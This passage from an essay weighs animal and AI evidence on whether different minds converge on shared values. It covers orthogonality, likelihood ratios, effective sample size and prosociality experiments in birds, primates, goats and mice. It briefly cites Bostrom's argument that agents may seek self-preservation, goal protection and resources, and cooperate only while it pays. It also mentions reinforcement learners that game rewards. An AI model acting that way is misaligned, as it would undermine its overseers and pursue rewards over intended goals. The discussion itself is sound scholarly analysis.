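# What evidence about nonhuman minds could bear on the convergence of values

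## What it means for different minds to share values

Values converge when minds with different origins come to hold the same values for some reason other than a shared source. Some people expect this of any mind that is intelligent or social enough. Others expect values to depend on each mind's history, so that a species with a different past, or a machine with different training, would care about other things. Researchers can look for evidence in animals, human societies, artificial agents that learn from one another, and language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply). But "the same values" can mean several things, and an observation that supports convergence in one sense may have no bearing on the others.

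Darwin, in *The Descent of Man*, separated two of these meanings with an example about bees. He argued that any animal with strong social instincts would "inevitably acquire a moral sense or conscience" once its intellect had developed about as far as the human one. In his account, a social animal always enjoys company and feels some sympathy for its companions, whereas hunger is strong for an hour and then hard to recall. An animal intelligent enough to keep reflecting on its past will therefore repeatedly notice that it gave in to a passing impulse against a lasting one, and it will feel bad about it. Language then lets the community express its wishes, and habit strengthens obedience to them.

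Darwin thought that an animal could develop a conscience that differed from ours. He argued that if people grew up in exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", as worker bees do, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would object. These people would still know whether they had done what they ought to. Darwin compared this to the sense of beauty, which various animals have even though they admire quite different things.

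So minds can share the form of morality without sharing its content. The form is having norms at all, meaning rules that members of a group hold one another to, and the content is what those norms require. The bees are a thought experiment, not evidence about actual minds, but the logical point does not depend on them. Someone who found guilt, blame and rules in an alien species would know that its morality had a familiar form, but would still have to find out what the rules were.

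Two of Darwin's contemporaries raised objections in 1872 that are still unresolved. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick felt sure that "a superior bee" would "aspire to a milder solution" of the hive's population problem. He was claiming that thinking changes values, so that a clever enough bee would reason its way out of killing its brothers. Darwin replied that many human societies had dealt with the same problem by killing infant girls, so the milder method was doubtful. His reply is weaker than it looks, because Sidgwick's claim was about what a mind would aspire to, which past human behavior doesn't settle.

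The writer Frances Power Cobbe complained that Darwin's example of bees killing their brothers turned the principles of social duty upside down. Darwin answered that the bees' instincts had arisen for the good of the community. Bees and people do then agree to some extent, but only when their values are described more loosely, as serving the group, which leaves out that bees kill their brothers and people protect theirs. Almost any two social species will agree if the description is vague enough, so a claim of shared values needs to describe the value specifically enough that the minds could have disagreed about it.

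### Final and instrumental values

A value here is something a mind tends to pursue, protect or approve of across situations. One act is not enough to establish a value, since a rat that frees a trapped companion once may have been curious about the latch. A final value is something a mind values for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something it values as a means to something else, as most people value money.

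Two societies can share norms while differing in their final values. Suppose the members of one society value paperclips for their own sake, and the members of another value staples in the same way. Both would plausibly forbid theft, since people who have to guard their wire have less time to make things with it. Both might also learn to send resources wherever they add the most to total output. A visitor who inferred from their similar laws that they had the same final values would be wrong.

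Philosophers have long relied on this kind of agreement. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* collects several cases. On a common reading, Kant's argument for helping others depends on the fact that any limited agent, whatever its goals, will sometimes need help to reach them. John Rawls's "primary goods" are things that a reasonable person would want whatever their idea of a good life. Christine Korsgaard holds that every rational agent has a reason to value its own capacity to have goals. Each argument is disputed, but all three are meant to show that people with different aims share a reason to do something good.

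In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that agents with a wide range of final goals would have instrumental reasons to preserve themselves and to keep their goals from changing. He added that such an agent might have reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove threats. An agent that wants only to calculate the digits of pi may cooperate with people only as long as cooperation yields more digits. Sharadin disputes the argument about resources, arguing that the leading philosophical accounts of what it is to promote a goal do not support it. Even so, the pi example shows why the difference between final and instrumental values matters to anyone collecting evidence. Two minds that agree only instrumentally will agree only while agreement serves their final goals, and an observer who never sees the circumstances change can't tell whether their agreement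 is of this kind.

Values that begin as means can also become ends. Bostrom notes that an agent might adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal, and let others verify this, because partners who could not trust it would refuse to deal with it. If social life often creates that pressure, staple makers and paperclip makers could start out keeping promises because it is useful and come to value it for its own sake. They would then share one final value, even though one group still wanted to make staples and the other paperclips.

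### Four claims and what would test them

People who say that different minds share values may mean that the minds behave alike, that they hold one another to the same norms, that they have the same final values, or that they would have the same values after reflection. Reflection here means revising one's values by reasoning about them with better information. These claims are listed roughly from easiest to hardest to establish.

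| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared behaviour | Unrelated minds do the same thing in comparable situations, such as helping a companion in trouble | They act differently although they face the same choice with the same means |
| Shared norms | Members of separate groups reproach or punish the same acts, including acts that did not harm them | One group enforces a rule that another ignores or reverses, as with Darwin's bees |
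| Shared final values | The minds go on pursuing the same thing when it brings them nothing else, or costs them something | The common pursuit ends once it stops paying |
| Shared values after reflection | Minds that start far apart move closer as they learn and reason more, without pressure to conform | Minds with the same information, reasoning equally well, settle in different places or drift apart |

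In every row, the supporting observation counts for much only if the minds reached their agreement independently.

Minds that match on one row of the table may not match on the next. They can behave alike without having any norms, and the stationery societies share norms but not final values. Reflection can also lead minds that agree now to disagree, or the reverse. The 2022 blog post *Science-informed normativity* is poorly suited to settling the matter, but it lays out the range of possibilities well.

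At one end of that range, very similar moral views end up far apart because of small differences in how people rework their moral concepts. At the other end, views that began far apart converge because they turn out to concern different aspects of one underlying thing. The post's author has defended the first position.

Present agreement is therefore a poor guide to the last row. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) note that people with very different worldviews all favour health, wealth and autonomy, and that many moral disagreements are really about consequences. They conclude that this supports only very limited convergence in the future. The distinction between final and instrumental values suggests one reason for caution, because health and wealth are useful for nearly any purpose, and people who agree on them can still disagree about how to use them. The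 convergence Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss also requires more than agreement in opinion. MacAskill writes in a summary that it must be widespread, accurate and motivational, so that decision-makers act on what they have come to believe.

The philosopher Michael Smith argued that moral debate has tended to produce agreement, and that the best explanation is that there are moral facts people can know. Hassan (2019), in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, objects that views may converge for reasons unrelated to rational debate about what is true. For example, if people changed their minds to fit in with their neighbours, their agreement would be evidence of conformity, but only weak evidence of reflection.

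### The convergent morality thesis

In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, a page of the Effective Altruism Forum, Cotton-Barratt suggests that there might be "a decently big attractor state of moral norms" among civilisations of evolved beings, meaning that many of them would arrive at similar norms from different starting points. Cotton-Barratt also defines a related idea, the convergent morality thesis, as the claim that some non-tiny share of possible minds would want approximately the same things after full reflection, and that these would coincide with what we would end up thinking good.

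Cotton-Barratt put the probability of the thesis at about 75%, up from 60% in a draft from two years earlier, and called the figure "non-robust". The main evidence comes from human experience: people who reflect on morality often reach answers and arguments that would have persuaded their former selves. But most of these people come from similar or overlapping cultures.

Cotton-Barratt also divided the possible outcomes of human reflection into three:

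- Each person ends up wanting something significantly different (40%).
- Many people converge, but on something peculiar to humans that other minds have no reason to share (15%).
- Human morality converges on something more universal, which some alien minds would reach too, perhaps mainly those that evolved in a social setting (45%).

The estimate for a purely human convergence of values is low on grounds of simplicity, because such a convergence would make human minds special in their closeness to one another. This penalty seems too harsh. Bostrom describes human minds as a small, tight cluster in the space of possible minds, with nearly identical brains, so it would not be odd for humans to converge on the same values while other minds did not.

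The figures are also hard to reconcile. The thesis gets 75%, but the universal outcome, the only one in which reflection alone leads to convergence with alien minds, gets 45%. Cotton-Barratt allows another route that could explain some of the difference, in which minds reach a common aim through a grand bargain, possibly without ever communicating. If we take the figures at face value, bargaining would have to succeed in more than half of the remaining cases to close the gap. And a bargain between paperclip makers and staple makers looks like compromise, since both sides still want what they wanted before. Cotton-Barratt is unsure whether convergence can be clearly separated from trade, because minds that observe the bargain might let it influence their reflection.

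### The orthogonality thesis, possible and likely

The best-known opposing view is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" can, in principle, be combined with "more or less any final goal". Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. Bostrom allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent system that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

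If the thesis is read as a claim about what is possible, no survey of actual minds could refute it. Even if every intelligent species in the galaxy prized honesty, a brilliant mind indifferent to honesty could still be possible. Only an argument that such a mind cannot exist would refute the thesis.

The claim that intelligent minds could have goals unrelated to ours is often taken to mean that they are *likely* to. Evidence can make this stronger claim more or less probable, because the claim is about the minds that evolution, training or other processes tend to produce. Bostrom distinguishes the two claims, noting that a combination of intelligence and goal may be logically possible but not easy to build. He expects intelligent aliens from a social species to have some familiar motives, such as loyalty to the group and resentment of free-riders, but says an artificial mind need not have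 any of them.

The orthogonality thesis and the convergent morality thesis can both be true. If a tenth of possible minds would agree on values after reflection, the other nine tenths could still include intelligent minds that want only paperclips. The disagreement is over how large the agreeing share is and which processes produce minds in it.

### Whether learning to think well brings morality with it

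In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, the philosopher Peter Railton (2020) gives an argument that intelligence and good values tend to arrive together. He explores the possibility of a "root connection", in which learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations depend on each other. If so, ethical sensitivity could not be removed from an intelligent mind without impairing the rest of it. Infants, for example, have to predict the people around them, and they do it better once they represent other people's goals and beliefs as separate from their own. This ability also lets them see how an action affects someone else.

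Railton cites psychopathy as suggestive evidence, since it tends to come with deficits in attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes, including for oneself. Clever manipulators are an obvious counterexample, but Railton answers that exploiting a community that shares knowledge is easier than building one. In trust games, where players gain by relying on each other but risk betrayal, no known human community mostly plays the narrowly self-interested strategy.

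However, this is evidence about humans, and a disorder of human development may damage two abilities that another kind of mind could acquire separately. Dung also argues, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, that moral understanding does not entail moral motivation. A machine far more intelligent than any human might give the best available answers about what it ought to do, and write excellent ethics papers, without caring about morality. If its only final goal is to make paperclips, it could reflect on that goal and still have no motive to replace it with a better one, since doing so would normally mean fewer paperclips.

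Dung grants that Railton's view is consistent with orthogonality as a claim about possibility, but also that it threatens the spirit of the thesis by making amoral superintelligence unlikely. The reply about motivation does not fully remove that threat, because Railton defines ethical sensitivity as a capacity to detect ethically relevant features and respond appropriately. The proposed connection therefore covers conduct as well as understanding. Whether it holds for minds unlike ours depends partly on how they learn.

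Dung points to reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Engineers can make such agents excellent at pursuing almost any reward, even a meaningless one. Some game-playing systems, for example, circle endlessly to collect points instead of playing the game as intended. This supports orthogonality for narrow skills. Dung leaves open whether a wide variety of rewards could also produce the ability to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks. If only some rewards could, general intelligence would limit which goals an agent could have, and Railton's connection would have some support beyond the human case.

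## When agreement between minds counts as evidence

Agreement between minds supports the convergence of values only if that agreement would have been less likely without convergence. Almost every animal pursues food, for example, but this is no evidence that values converge, because people who think values depend on history would expect it too.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Arbital's *Likelihood ratio*, a page from an online guide to mathematics, gives the example of a murder with a knife. If Professor Plum were the killer, there would be a 25% chance that he used a knife, and if Mrs White were the killer, a 5% chance. The knife therefore favours Plum's guilt over White's by a factor of five. It makes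 no difference that a knife was an unlikely choice for either of them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* explains, the strength of evidence depends on the relative size of the two probabilities, not on how large either one is.

The probability that Plum did it also depends on what the detective believed beforehand. The detective updates by multiplying the earlier odds by the likelihood ratio. If White had seemed four times as likely as Plum, a ratio of 5 would raise the odds on Plum from 1:4 to 5:4, or from 20% to about 56%.

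### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that if wide convergence is true, an intelligent social lineage (a line of descent) has a 0.8 probability of showing some value, such as concern for companions in trouble. If the rival view is true, and values depend on history, the probability is 0.3. Someone initially gives convergence a probability of 0.2, which is odds of 1:4.

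Finding the value in one lineage gives a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, and raises the probability of convergence from 20% to 40%. If three lineages acquired the value independently, the ratios multiply to about 19, so the odds become 19:4 and the probability rises to about 83%.

If all three lineages instead inherited the value from one ancestor, an observer would see the same thing, but the value would have arisen only once. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2.7 again, and the probability rises only to 40%. This assumes that lineages never lose a value they have inherited. If they often do, all three keeping it would be some evidence that something about their way of life maintains it, but showing how often such values disappear would take separate evidence.

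A lineage that lacks the value is also evidence. Its likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.7, which favours the rival view by 3.5 to 1, so it outweighs a lineage that has the value. If two independent lineages show the value and a third lacks it, the probability of convergence is about 34%. Someone who heard only about the first two would put it at 64%.

The result also depends heavily on the figure of 0.3. A defender of the rival view might put it at 0.6 instead, because helping companions is useful to almost any animal that lives in a group. Three independent lineages would then raise the probability of convergence from 20% to only about 37%. This is why agreement on instrumental values is weak evidence.

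Some statisticians would object to putting numbers on these hypotheses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, likelihoodists accept likelihoods as objective only when a hypothesis implies precise chances, and the hypothesis that values tend to converge does not. Two researchers could agree about every animal they had studied and still disagree about what the animals show, because they disagree about what each hypothesis predicts. The arithmetic is still useful because it shows which assumption they disagree about.

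So far the example has treated values as if researchers could see them directly. Suppose instead that a test comes out positive 90% of the time when the value is present and 50% of the time when it is absent. Experiments on whether animals object to unfairness face this kind of problem, because an animal that refuses a reward may simply have expected better food. The probability of a positive result is then:

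- under convergence, 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82;
- under the rival view, 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62.

The likelihood ratio for one positive result falls from 2.7 to about 1.3. Three independent positive results then raise the probability of convergence from 20% to only about 37%, even though the lineages are as independent as before.

Even the 37% figure is right only if the test's errors are independent. Suppose instead there is a 50% chance that the test has a flaw that makes every animal without the value pass, and that without the flaw, none of them passes. The overall false positive rate is still 50%, but the flaw affects either all three results or none. Three positives then raise the probability only to about 24%.

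Repeating a test helps very little if every run shares the same flaw. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten repeated ratings of the same items by one language model were worth between one and two independent ratings. For the model with the most strongly correlated ratings, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the equivalent number of independent ratings from 1.116 to 1.123. A second test that could go wrong in a different way would be much more informative than another run of the first.

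### The effective number of cases

Those figures come from a formula that survey statisticians developed because people in the same household or village tend to give similar answers. The effective number of cases is the number of independent observations that a set of correlated ones is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of cases and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. If each case has variance v, the average of the n cases has variance (v/n)(1 + (n − 1)ρ), and the average of m independent cases has variance v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the formula. The n cases count as n independent cases when ρ is 0 and as one case when ρ is 1.

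Suppose researchers study 23 closely related species and ρ is 0.9. The effective number is 23/20.8, or about 1.1. Adding more species of the same kind would hardly help, because the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, or about 1.11. Adding a single unrelated species would nearly double the effective number.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how misleading unanimous agreement can be. Nine language models from seven model families judged how pairs of sentences were related, for instance whether one followed from the other. Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate independent judges would have been right more than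 99.9% of the time.

The formula assumes that all cases have the same variance and that every pair is equally correlated. Kohli checked the second assumption with a method that does not need it and got almost the same answer, but animals are less evenly related than Kohli's cases. Suppose there are 20 monkey species and 3 crow species, with a correlation of 0.9 within each group and none between them. The average correlation is 0.69, for which the formula gives an effective number of 1.4. Treating the groups separately gives about 1.1 for each, or 2.2 in total. The first figure is lower because it gives every species equal weight, so the monkeys count for much more than the crows. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the general condition in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*. When the cases are equally informative apart from their errors, equal weights are best only if each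 case's errors overlap with the others' to the same total extent.

An average correlation can hide other patterns too. In experiments with panels of language models, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that when a small group of judges shared a weakness, the average correlation could fall even as the majority's decisions became less reliable. They also warn that the effective number, about 3.5 for their main panel of ten judges, describes how precise the average is and does not mean that three or four judges could replace the panel. For the same reason, we shouldn't expect an exact answer from raising a likelihood ratio to the power of 1.1.

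The hardest part in practice is estimating ρ. If all 23 species show a value, there is no variation from which to calculate a correlation. Convergence would also produce some agreement, and discounting that agreement would assume the answer. ρ should include only the correlation that would exist whichever hypothesis was true, because of shared ancestry, borrowing between neighbouring societies, or overlap in the text language models learned from. Researchers have to estimate this from the history of the minds, which for animals means working out which traits they inherited.

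### Telling inheritance from independent origin

Thousands of mammal species have both hair and mammary glands because they inherited them from shared ancestors. *Evolutionary Sample Size and Consilience in Phylogenetic Comparative Analysis* (Gardner and Organ, 2021) points out that each trait evolved only once, and shows that a widely used statistical model nevertheless supports the conclusion that the two traits evolved in a linked way. For traits that are simply present or absent, the effective number of cases cannot exceed the number of independent evolutionary changes, however many species biologists observe. *Phylogenetic effective sample size* (2015) takes this point from earlier work by Martins and Hansen.

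Biologists have methods that correct for shared ancestry, but these can fail too. In *Rethinking phylogenetic comparative methods*, Uyeda, Zenil-Ferguson and Pennell (2018) simulated two unrelated traits in a family tree with two large branches, and added a single abrupt change in both traits at the base of one branch. The larger this change, the more often standard corrections still showed a significant relationship between the traits. They could also show a false relationship between brain size and concern for companions if both had increased abruptly once, by coincidence, in the ancestor of one large group.

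However, relatedness does not always make cases dependent. Uyeda and colleagues recall a neglected remark by the biologist Joseph Felsenstein, whose 1985 paper made the problem famous. If a trait responds almost instantly to present conditions, ancestry leaves no mark on it, and even close relatives can count as separate cases. Researchers would have to find out whether a given value changes that quickly.

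The camera eye shows how biologists establish that a trait evolved twice. Vertebrates and octopuses both have eyes in which a lens focuses an image on a sheet of light-sensitive cells. These eyes evolved independently only if the last common ancestor of the two groups lacked them, and the best evidence for that comes from its other descendants. As *Developmental Principles* notes, chordates without backbones and molluscs other than cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses and squid) have simpler eyes. Yoshida and Ogura (2011), in *Genetic mechanisms involved in the evolution of the cephalopod camera eye*, list mirror, pinhole and compound eyes among the other molluscs. If the common ancestor had a camera eye, many lineages would have had to lose it.

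The two eyes are also built differently. *A single-cell atlas of the bobtail squid visual and nervous system* (Gavriouchkina, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes how light in a vertebrate's eye crosses several layers of cells before it reaches the light-sensitive ones, whereas in a cephalopod's eye it reaches them directly. Separate histories, rather than the need to see clearly, explain why vertebrates have the more awkward arrangement.

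Yet the eyes did not evolve entirely independently. *Pax6*, a gene that helps to build eyes in both insects and vertebrates, is older than the eyes, and according to *Using Genetic Networks and Homology to Understand the Evolution of Phenotypic Traits*, different lineages separately began using it to build them. Gavriouchkina and colleagues cite a finding that over 60% of the gene transcripts in the octopus eye have counterparts in vertebrate eyes. Their own comparison suggests that two types of light-sensitive cell may already have existed in the common ancestor. *The new biology* concludes that some parts of eyes share an origin and others do not. The camera design therefore counts as two independent cases, but the light-detecting cells may count as only one.

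The same reasoning applies to values. Suppose crows and chimpanzees both cared about companions in distress. To find out whether this concern arose twice, researchers would look at lizards, turtles and other descendants of the ancestor that birds and mammals share. If those animals showed no such concern, two origins would be more plausible. This evidence would be weaker than the evidence about eyes, because biologists can dissect an eye but have to infer a value from behaviour, and a lizard might care about its companions yet fail a test that suits apes. The concern could also have evolved twice from the same inherited hormones and learning mechanisms, just as eyes evolved separately from shared inherited components.

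### Shared starting points and shared surroundings

Traits that evolved independently can still be alike because their lineages started out similar. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, reviewed laboratory experiments and comparisons between species, and concluded that evolution often repeats itself among close relatives, but less as their histories diverge. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, both dig grubs out of dead wood, but woodpeckers use their beaks and the aye-aye uses its fingers, because each adapted the anatomy it inherited. Even lineages with the same starting point may evolve differently. In one long experiment with the bacterium *E. coli*, only one of twelve populations evolved the ability to grow on citrate in the presence of oxygen, even after more than 65,000 generations, and this depended on particular earlier mutations.

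Some evidence suggests that behaviour is less tied to evolutionary history than anatomy is. Ord and Summers (2015), in *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation*, surveyed ten years of published reports of animals separately evolving similar adaptations. Most reports concerned close relatives, especially for body form, but reports of similar behaviour were also common among distant relatives. However, there are many more pairs of distant relatives than of close ones, so distant pairs should have dominated if history made no difference, and they did not for any kind of trait. The survey also reflects what biologists chose to study and publish.

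If ten monkey species had each evolved concern for companions separately, all ten would still have started with a monkey's brain and a monkey's way of raising young. They would be good evidence about how monkeys tend to evolve, but much weaker evidence about how an octopus would.

Surroundings can also be a common cause, but that doesn't always make the agreement misleading, because convergence often works through shared pressures. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because water resists them both in the same way, as it would in any ocean. If living in groups similarly produced concern for companions, finding that concern in many social species would support convergence. The agreement is misleading when it depends on something peculiar to one place, or when one lineage's evolution brought about the other's.

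Birds and mammals are the most important case because they are the obvious candidates for two separate origins of intelligence and social life. One objection to counting them as two is that they evolved in each other's presence. On this argument, intelligence evolves only where it gives an advantage, and much of that advantage comes from competing with other intelligent animals. Intelligent mammals may have made intelligence more useful to birds, and vice versa, which would make the two closer to a single case. Octopuses might be a better second case because life in the sea is largely separate from life on land, though they do meet marine mammals and are much less social than birds or mammals.

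The reply is that mammals compete with many kinds of animal, most of which did not become especially intelligent. Competition within a species, or between species that live in much the same way, probably matters more than competition between a crow and a monkey. This seems right, but birds and mammals still aren't fully independent cases, since they have also shared predators, climates and food supplies. The objection is weaker for values than for intelligence. Competing with clever rivals favors cleverness in birds, but it's less obvious why it would favor caring about companions, unless it made living in groups more worthwhile. In the invented example, counting birds and mammals as two cases that both show the value raises the probability of convergence from 20% to 64%, and counting them as one raises it to 40%. The right count is probably between one and two, and nearer to two.

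## Helping and cooperation in distantly related animals

Some birds and mammals feed, groom or defend their companions to their own detriment. Even if this helping evolved separately in the two groups, how strongly it supports the convergence of values depends on why it evolved and what motivates the helpers. Selection acts on the effects of behaviour, so biologists can often explain why helping spread without knowing what any particular helper was trying to do.

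### How selection can favour helping

A gene that makes an animal give up food or safety for others should become rarer, because the helper leaves fewer young and those it helps leave more. *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour* (Kopp, Kanngiesser and colleagues, 2024) describes two conditions that can offset this disadvantage.

One is kinship. Relatives tend to carry copies of the same genes, so a gene can spread by making its carriers help their relatives. Biologists call this kin selection, and William Hamilton worked out in 1964 when it favours helping:

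r × b > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper loses, b is the number the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness, roughly the chance that both inherited the same copy of a gene from a recent ancestor. For full siblings r is 0.5, and for half-siblings it is 0.25. Suppose a bird can help feed a neighbour's brood, losing one chick of its own but saving three of the neighbour's. Selection favours helping if the neighbour is a full sibling, because r × b is 1.5, which is greater than c, but favours keeping the food if the neighbour is a half-sibling, because r × b is then 0.75.

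The other condition is that the recipient is likely enough to return the favour. Robert Trivers called this reciprocal altruism. If the helper loses c by helping and gains b with probability p when the favour is returned, helping benefits it on average when p × b exceeds c. This is Hamilton's rule with the probability of return in place of relatedness. Rats behave as this condition requires. *Exploring rodent prosociality* (Charron, Talbot and Plamondon, 2025) reviews experiments in which rats gave partners about as much help as they had received from them. Rats that had met helpful partners also became more helpful to other rats, which is harder to explain because those other rats had not helped them.

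An animal may also depend on its group. A bird that needs companions to defend a nest or raise its young gains from keeping them alive, even if they never return a particular favour. Brucks, Dam and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the drivers of inter- and intraspecific differences in prosociality*, call this the interdependency hypothesis.

An animal can help others without calculating any of this or wanting descendants. A monkey might care about an infant for the infant's own sake, even though the genes behind that care spread only because of their effect on reproduction. Selection can therefore produce final values. But all three explanations imply that animals will rarely help unrelated strangers whom they don't need and won't meet again.

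### Giving food to companions

Prosocial behaviour is behaviour that benefits another individual, whatever its motive. Kopp and colleagues use a narrower definition that also requires the animal to intend the benefit, and they note that special controls are often needed to rule out accidental benefits. The group service test includes such controls. One animal works a device that brings food within reach of its companions but not within its own reach. The researchers then repeat the test with no food, or with food that none of the animals can reach. An animal that just likes sitting on the device, or is excited by the sight of food, should use the device as often in at least one of these controls as in the real test.

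Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014), in *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, gave the test to 24 groups from 15 primate species, including humans. The best predictor of how much a species helped was how much care its infants receive from individuals other than their mothers. Species that raise young this way are called cooperative breeders. The paper proposes that selection for looking after others' infants produced a more general readiness to help, and that our own ancestors became unusually cooperative when they began raising children together.

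The 15 species provide less evidence than their number suggests. According to *Proactive prosociality in a cooperatively breeding corvid, the azure-winged magpie (Cyanopica cyana)*, all the cooperative breeders in the sample apart from humans belonged to one family, the marmosets and tamarins. The sample therefore contains about two independent origins of cooperative breeding, and one of them is the human case that the theory was meant to explain. In addition, according to *Data simulations of Burkart et al. 2014_The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, 11 of the 15 species were represented by a single group, so an apparent difference between two species might only be a difference between the groups tested.

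In *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids*, Horn, Bugnyar and colleagues (2020) extended the test beyond primates to 72 birds in 11 groups from eight species of corvid, the family of crows, ravens, jays and magpies. When a bird landed on a perch, a seesaw tipped and food rolled towards its companions. The bird had to stay on the perch until one of them took the food. Brucks and colleagues later built the same device for four species of parrot, and 32 of their 39 birds learned enough to take the main test.

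| Species | Cooperative breeder | Food delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Azure-winged magpie | Yes | 98% and 64% (two groups) |
| Carrion crow | Yes | 57% |
| New Caledonian crow | Probably not | 70% and 0% (two groups) |
| Eurasian jackdaw | No | 33% |
| Common raven | No | 21% |
| Large-billed crow | No | 16% |
| Rook | No | 2% |
| Siberian jay | No | 0% and 0% (two groups) |
| Eclectus parrot | Yes | 98% |
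| Blue-headed macaw | No | 94% |
| Galah | No | 78% |
| African grey parrot | No | 25% |

Among the corvids, the two cooperative breeders gave more than most of the others. Horn and colleagues' analysis supports a link between cooperative breeding and giving, though mainly in females. Males gave more in species that nest in colonies, perhaps because colonial life requires tolerance of neighbours. The overall result is somewhat fragile. When the researchers repeated the analysis leaving out one species at a time, most versions agreed with the original, but cooperative breeding was only marginally important without the large-billed crows, and no factor was supported without the jackdaws.

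Testing one group per species is not enough to compare how generous species are. Among New Caledonian crows, one group of three birds delivered 70% of the food and one group of two delivered none. If a researcher had tested only one of these groups, the species would have ranked either among the most generous corvids or at the bottom, depending on the group.

The parrot results are even less clear. The eclectus, the only cooperative breeder of the four species, came first, but the macaws did nearly as well without breeding cooperatively. The ranking also changed when Brucks and colleagues repeated the test after a break of 2 to 10 weeks, with the greys rising from 25% to 82.5% and the galahs falling from 78% to 47%. Two eclectus and two galahs had learned that repeatedly stepping on the perch made the trials in which they could feed themselves come sooner. When these birds are excluded, eclectus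 deliveries fall from nearly all trials to about half.

The crow and parrot percentages also measure different things. Horn and colleagues counted only food from birds that used the perch significantly more in the real test than in both controls, whereas Brucks and colleagues counted every delivery. Only six of the 32 parrots did better in the real test than in both controls, and none of the six was a grey, so the greys' first score would be zero under Horn and colleagues' rule. Brucks and colleagues conclude that most parrot species are genuinely prosocial, but they tested one captive group from each of four species, out of more than 350, which is too few to support that conclusion.

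Birds gave more food to the companions they preened and fed most, as reciprocity or dependence would predict. But they also gave more to unrelated birds than to relatives, which is the opposite of what kin selection seems to predict. This preference for unrelated birds may reflect the shortage of possible mates in a zoo group, and it was weaker when the analysis included only birds that had done better in the test than in at least one control. Male eclectus parrots gave mostly to females, whom groups of males also feed in the wild. For these males, the test may have measured how readily they carry out their usual feeding role, which is narrower than concern for companions.

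The goat experiment comes closest to a null result. *Do goats exhibit prosocial motivation?* (Pahl, Rault and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 12 dwarf goats with a "Fake Apple Tree", a pivoting arm with a platform at one end and a food dispenser at the other. A goat standing on the platform lowered the dispenser for its partner. The researchers classed the act as selfish if the goat headed for the dispenser within five seconds of stepping off, and as prosocial if it did not. They counted 1,044 selfish acts and 537 prosocial ones, and only one goat was clearly prosocial overall.

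The goats did use the platform more when there was food to deliver. But the control sessions also lacked the light and motor noise that announced food, so the goats may have been less interested. The method of classification is also a problem, because acts were most often classed as "prosocial" in the control sessions, when the dispenser was empty and nobody could benefit from a goat walking away from it. Pahl and colleagues accept that they cannot separate the motives, and that some goats may have been exploring or playing.

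### Which of these cases are independent

Marmosets and azure-winged magpies probably did not inherit their readiness to give food from a common ancestor. That ancestor lived more than 300 million years ago, and many of its descendants give little or nothing in similar tests. Brucks and colleagues list food-giving rates from earlier studies of 60.9% for marmosets, 7.7% for macaques, 3.1% for capuchin monkeys and 2% for bonobos. *Adult bonobos show no prosociality* reports that bonobos also failed a second kind of test. If the ancestor had shared food readily with adult companions, many lineages would have had to lose the habit.

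Relatedness between species explained little of the variation in helping among the corvids that Horn and colleagues studied. This could mean that helping changes quickly as species evolve, in which case even related species count as partly separate cases. But unreliable measurements would also hide any resemblance between related species, and the results from the two groups of New Caledonian crows suggest that these measurements are unreliable.

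It is therefore safest to count the separate origins of cooperative breeding that go with high scores. There are four or five: humans, the marmoset family, eclectus parrots, and one or two among the corvids. But Horn and colleagues mention cotton-top tamarins and meerkats, both cooperative breeders, among the species that have failed to show prosocial tendencies in experiments. Because the experiments differed, the method may explain these failures, but it may also explain some of the successes.

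### Mice that tend unconscious companions

Experiments with food show that an animal helps but reveal little about why. In 2025, four research teams reported a kind of helping in mice that involves no food, and they recorded or altered activity in the helper's brain.

*Reviving-like prosocial behavior in response to unconscious or dead conspecifics in rodents* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how mice responded to an anaesthetised companion. The mice first sniffed and groomed it. If it stayed still, they began to bite its mouth and pull its tongue, stopping when it started to move. The pulling opened the companion's airway, and the companion woke sooner. According to Scientific American's *Mouse-to-Mouse Resuscitation*, when the researchers put an object in the unconscious mouse's mouth, the other mouse usually removed it. None of the helpers had met an unconscious mouse before,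 so they cannot have learned the behaviour from experience with one.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal*, found out why a bystander mouse's rescue-like behaviour helps wake an anaesthetised mouse. Pinching an anaesthetised mouse's tongue woke it sooner, but pinching its paw or back did not. They also traced a nerve pathway from the tongue to a part of the brain that controls arousal.

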